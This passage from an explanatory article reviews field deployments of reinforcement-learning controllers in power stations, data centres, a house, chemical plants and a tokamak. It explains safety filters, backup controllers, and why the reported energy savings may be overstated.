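Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so the team and Trane had to relax them. The paper doesn't report how often the old controller took over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

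### Power stations, a data centre and a house

DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power stations, advised operators rather than controlling the plant itself. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *DeepThermal* that they installed it at four stations in China. They started with one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables, such as valve positions. After merging similar variables, they had one to two million records, each with 100 to 170 numbers for the state and 30 to 50 for the action.

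They trained a neural network on these records to imitate the combustion process, then trained the policy on a mixture of real and predicted records. They discarded a prediction if adding a little noise to its inputs changed it too much. If a prediction described a situation that was rare in the log, they divided its reward by 1 + κ × d, where d is how far the situation falls below a familiarity threshold. In their benchmark tests κ was 5, so a shortfall of 0.2 halved the reward.

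The choice of hyperparameters mattered. A looser cut-off for discarding noisy predictions worked better on one simulated dataset, while a stricter one worked better on another. The paper lists learning rates and network sizes for the power stations, but it doesn't give the cut-offs or explain how the team chose any of these values.

Operators followed the recommendations by hand in tests of about one to two hours. In the six tests with published figures, combustion efficiency rose by between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. Each figure is the highest efficiency during a test minus the efficiency at its start, which favours the new controller. If efficiency only fluctuated at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would exceed the first by 0.46 points on average. Readings a minute apart aren't independent, so the real bias is probably smaller.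 Other measurements also improved, with exhaust temperature falling by almost 9°C in one test, so some of the gain is probably real. The paper reports no tests longer than these, so it doesn't establish whether the gain would last a season.

The same lead researcher later put a policy trained from logs in direct control of a data centre's cooling. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of tests, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no breach of the safety limits. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the more cautious approach of training in a simulator, because a policy that learned on the live system might let the servers overheat.

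*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in an occupied house in Indiana. For a month, a reinforcement-learning controller adjusted a heat pump's thermostat, starting from a policy it had learned without a simulator by imitating historical data. For another month, the researchers used model predictive control, a standard method that plans ahead with a model and revises the plan at every step.

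The learned controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%) compared with a constant thermostat setting, after a correction for the weather. Model predictive control cut it by 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). The intervals are too wide to show which controller saved more energy. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, which may account for some of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

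The researchers had planned to use an existing algorithm, Gnu-RL, but found it unworkable and modified it. They estimate that deploying the learned controller in another house would take six days of engineering, compared with nine for model predictive control.

### Plants that had a simulator

The longest-running controller in these reports operates a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the controller's maker, Yokogawa, the plant's owner chose this column because conventional control had failed there. Operators were instead adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

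Yokogawa (2022) trained the controller in a simulator it had built from the plant's design information. Engineers checked the controller's choices against past and live data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and entered the ones they accepted. No published account explains how the engineers chose the hyperparameters.

The controller first ran the valves by itself for 35 days in early 2022. According to Control Global, nobody took over by hand and every product met its specification. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to the plant, the controller has been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

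Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this is 40% of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant is a smaller percentage. The figure also compares steam use before and after the controller took over from manual valve operation, and the saving over a good automatic controller might be much smaller. The pump's owner, whose old controller already works, shouldn't expect a similar gain.

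The accounts differ on how well the controller handles changes to the plant. The 2023 release says the same model remained in use after engineers modified equipment during a maintenance shutdown. The later customer story says an improved version began running in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns, but it isn't clear how much the plant changed while the same model stayed in use.

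In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the process that removes acidic gases from natural gas. These controllers also learned in a simulator, and engineers put them into service in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. The company was still evaluating the installation when it published these figures.

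A good simulator matters even more for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published a controller that adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The physics of these plasmas is understood well enough to simulate, so the researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation and ran it on the real machine without further training. A conventional controller formed the plasma before the learned policy took over. Each experiment lasted only a second or two, and success meant holding the plasma in a planned shape, so the results are evidence that a policy can transfer from a simulator to a real machine, but not that it can operate reliably for long periods.

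Gazi and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when a controller can practise extensively in the real setting or an accurate simulator, and conditions change little afterwards. The pump's owner has neither advantage. BCOOLER, DeepThermal and the data-centre controller are better precedents for her than Yokkaichi, although Yokkaichi has by far the longest record.

### Action limits and safety filters

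All these installations restricted what the learned controller could do. The simplest restriction is a fixed range for each action. BCOOLER, for example, could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52°F. But a fixed range does not change with the plant's state, and opening an inlet valve fully may be harmless when a tank is empty but dangerous when it is almost full.

A *safety filter* predicts the result of each proposed action and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that keeps a safety condition true. Suppose a tank's level is 90 and must not exceed 100. The condition is that one step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin:

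100 − next level ≥ 0.8 × (100 − current level).

The margin is 10, so the next level may be at most 92. If the learned controller proposes an inflow that would raise the level to 95, the filter reduces the inflow until the predicted level is 92. It does not change an inflow that would lead to 91. From 92, the next limits are 93.6 and 94.9, so the level can approach 100 but never reach it. Engineers call a margin used this way a *barrier function*.

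The filter needs an accurate reading of the water level, a model of how each action changes it, and an upper limit on disturbances. If rain can add 1 unit per step, the filter must aim for 91 instead of 92, and if rain can add 3, it must aim for 89, which means pumping water out.

Sometimes no action meets the filter's condition. At a level of 99, the next level must be at most 99.2, so with up to 3 units of rain the pump would have to remove 2.8 units in one step, which it can't do if its maximum is 2. The engineer therefore has to choose a condition that the pump can always meet, perhaps by keeping the level further from the limit.

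A rough model of the plant can be enough for a cautious filter. Without rain, if the valve lets in 50% more water than the model predicts, a planned rise of 2 becomes a rise of 3, and the level reaches 93. Because the filter allows only a fifth of the margin per step, the tank overflows only if the true rise is more than five times the predicted one. If the filter allowed the whole margin in one step, any underestimate could cause an overflow. However, the stricter limit may also block useful actions.

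Avoiding a limit doesn't make the system stable. Suppose the target level is 50, and the learned controller keeps moving the level from 30 to 70 and back in steps of 5. Every step satisfies the condition, so the filter never intervenes, but the level never settles. To rule this out, the engineer would need a second condition requiring the level to get closer to the target over time, as in a Lyapunov proof, and a model accurate enough to check it.

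### Backup controllers and switching rules

A plant that replaces a working controller can keep the old one as a backup. At BCOOLER's two sites, the old controller controlled the plant by default until an operator switched to BCOOLER. The old controller automatically took over again if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. The team and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off at any time. Only a person could switch it back on, which prevented the plant from switching rapidly between the two controllers.

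The first of these rules acts only after a breach. That was acceptable for water temperatures, where small breaches do little harm, but a membrane can tear, so the old controller has to take over while it can still prevent the damage. Suppose the tank's level can rise by up to 4 units per step, and the old controller needs three steps to stop the rise. The level could then rise by 12 units after the switch, plus 4 in the step before the next check, so the learned controller may continue only while the level is at or below 84, which is 16 units below the limit.

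The backup controller must be safe in the state where it takes over. A policy that explores could bring the pump to a pressure the old controller has never handled, and years of good service at other pressures wouldn't show how the old controller would behave there.

In robotics, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) compute a backup that covers every state from which it can guarantee success (*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*). They divide the possible positions and velocities of a robot's hand into small cells. For each cell and command, they work out which cells the hand could enter next, allowing for bounded disturbances and measurement errors. They then find commands that are sure to bring the hand to the goal without hitting an obstacle. While the robot moves, a supervisor overrides the learned motion if it would be unsafe or would stop the hand from reaching the goal.

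This gives a stronger guarantee than a filter that only avoids limits, because the hand also reaches its goal. But it requires the robot's equations, its motor limits and correct bounds on every disturbance. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of boxes does in a stability verifier. A hand moving in three dimensions has only six variables, but dividing each of BCOOLER's 50 measurements into ten intervals would make 10⁵⁰ cells.

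The Yokkaichi plant used several layers of simpler safeguards. Fixed rules limited the learned controller, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block an operation unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators could also return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company that owns the plant, told a Yokogawa users' conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier," according to Control Global.

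### How far to trust the reported gains

Each report compares a plant's performance under the new controller with an estimate of what it would have been without it. A before-and-after comparison can be very misleading if conditions change. Water at 15°C is about a quarter less viscous than at 5°C, so pushing the same flow through a membrane takes about a quarter less pressure. If a plant installed a controller in winter, with water at 5°C, and measured the results in late spring, at 15°C, the controller would seem to have reduced the pressure by about a quarter even if it had done nothing.

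Alternating controllers every day, as BCOOLER's team did, removes most of this bias. For the pump, a coin toss each morning would be safer, because strict alternation could give one controller all the clean days if operators clean the membrane every second day. Neither schedule deals with slow clogging, because each controller starts with a membrane that the other may have clogged. BCOOLER's team could ignore the first two hours after each changeover and be fairly sure that the previous controller's effects had faded. The owner would need longer periods, or two membranes running side by side.

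Savings in one part of a plant can also increase costs in another. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five cold days in a building where a new controller ran the heating in only a quarter of the floor area. It kept that quarter cooler, so heat flowed in from the other rooms, which then needed more heating:

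| | Cost under old controller | Cost with new controller in one quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | −18% |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | +4% |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −1.5% |

They found that only 34 of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings involved control of the whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings. BCOOLER's figures could have a milder version of the problem, because its reward counted the chiller plant's energy but not that of fans elsewhere in the building. Warmer water might have made those fans use more energy.

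Employees of the companies that built or sold the controllers wrote or co-wrote most of the industrial reports. They know the plants best, but they also have a reason to present good results, and outsiders rarely get the data to check those results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's 2016 report of a 40% cut in cooling energy drew criticism because it had no peer review and nobody could reproduce it. It is also unclear whether Google's data centres used reinforcement learning. Jerry Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one used there, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data centres without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control.

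Companies also have little reason to publish projects that fail, which could considerably distort the record. In the Indiana house, the confidence interval for the learned controller implies a typical error of about nine percentage points after a month. If 20 plants each ran a trial of that precision with a controller that saved nothing, about three would still measure savings above 10%. If only those three published, readers would see three successes and no failures. Better trials are less vulnerable to this, and a controller that a plant has kept for four years is unlikely to be useless. But nobody knows how many similar projects ended without a published report, so the pump's owner can't estimate her chance of success from the published cases. She could ask a supplier how many installations it has started, how many still run, and how often operators have had to take over.
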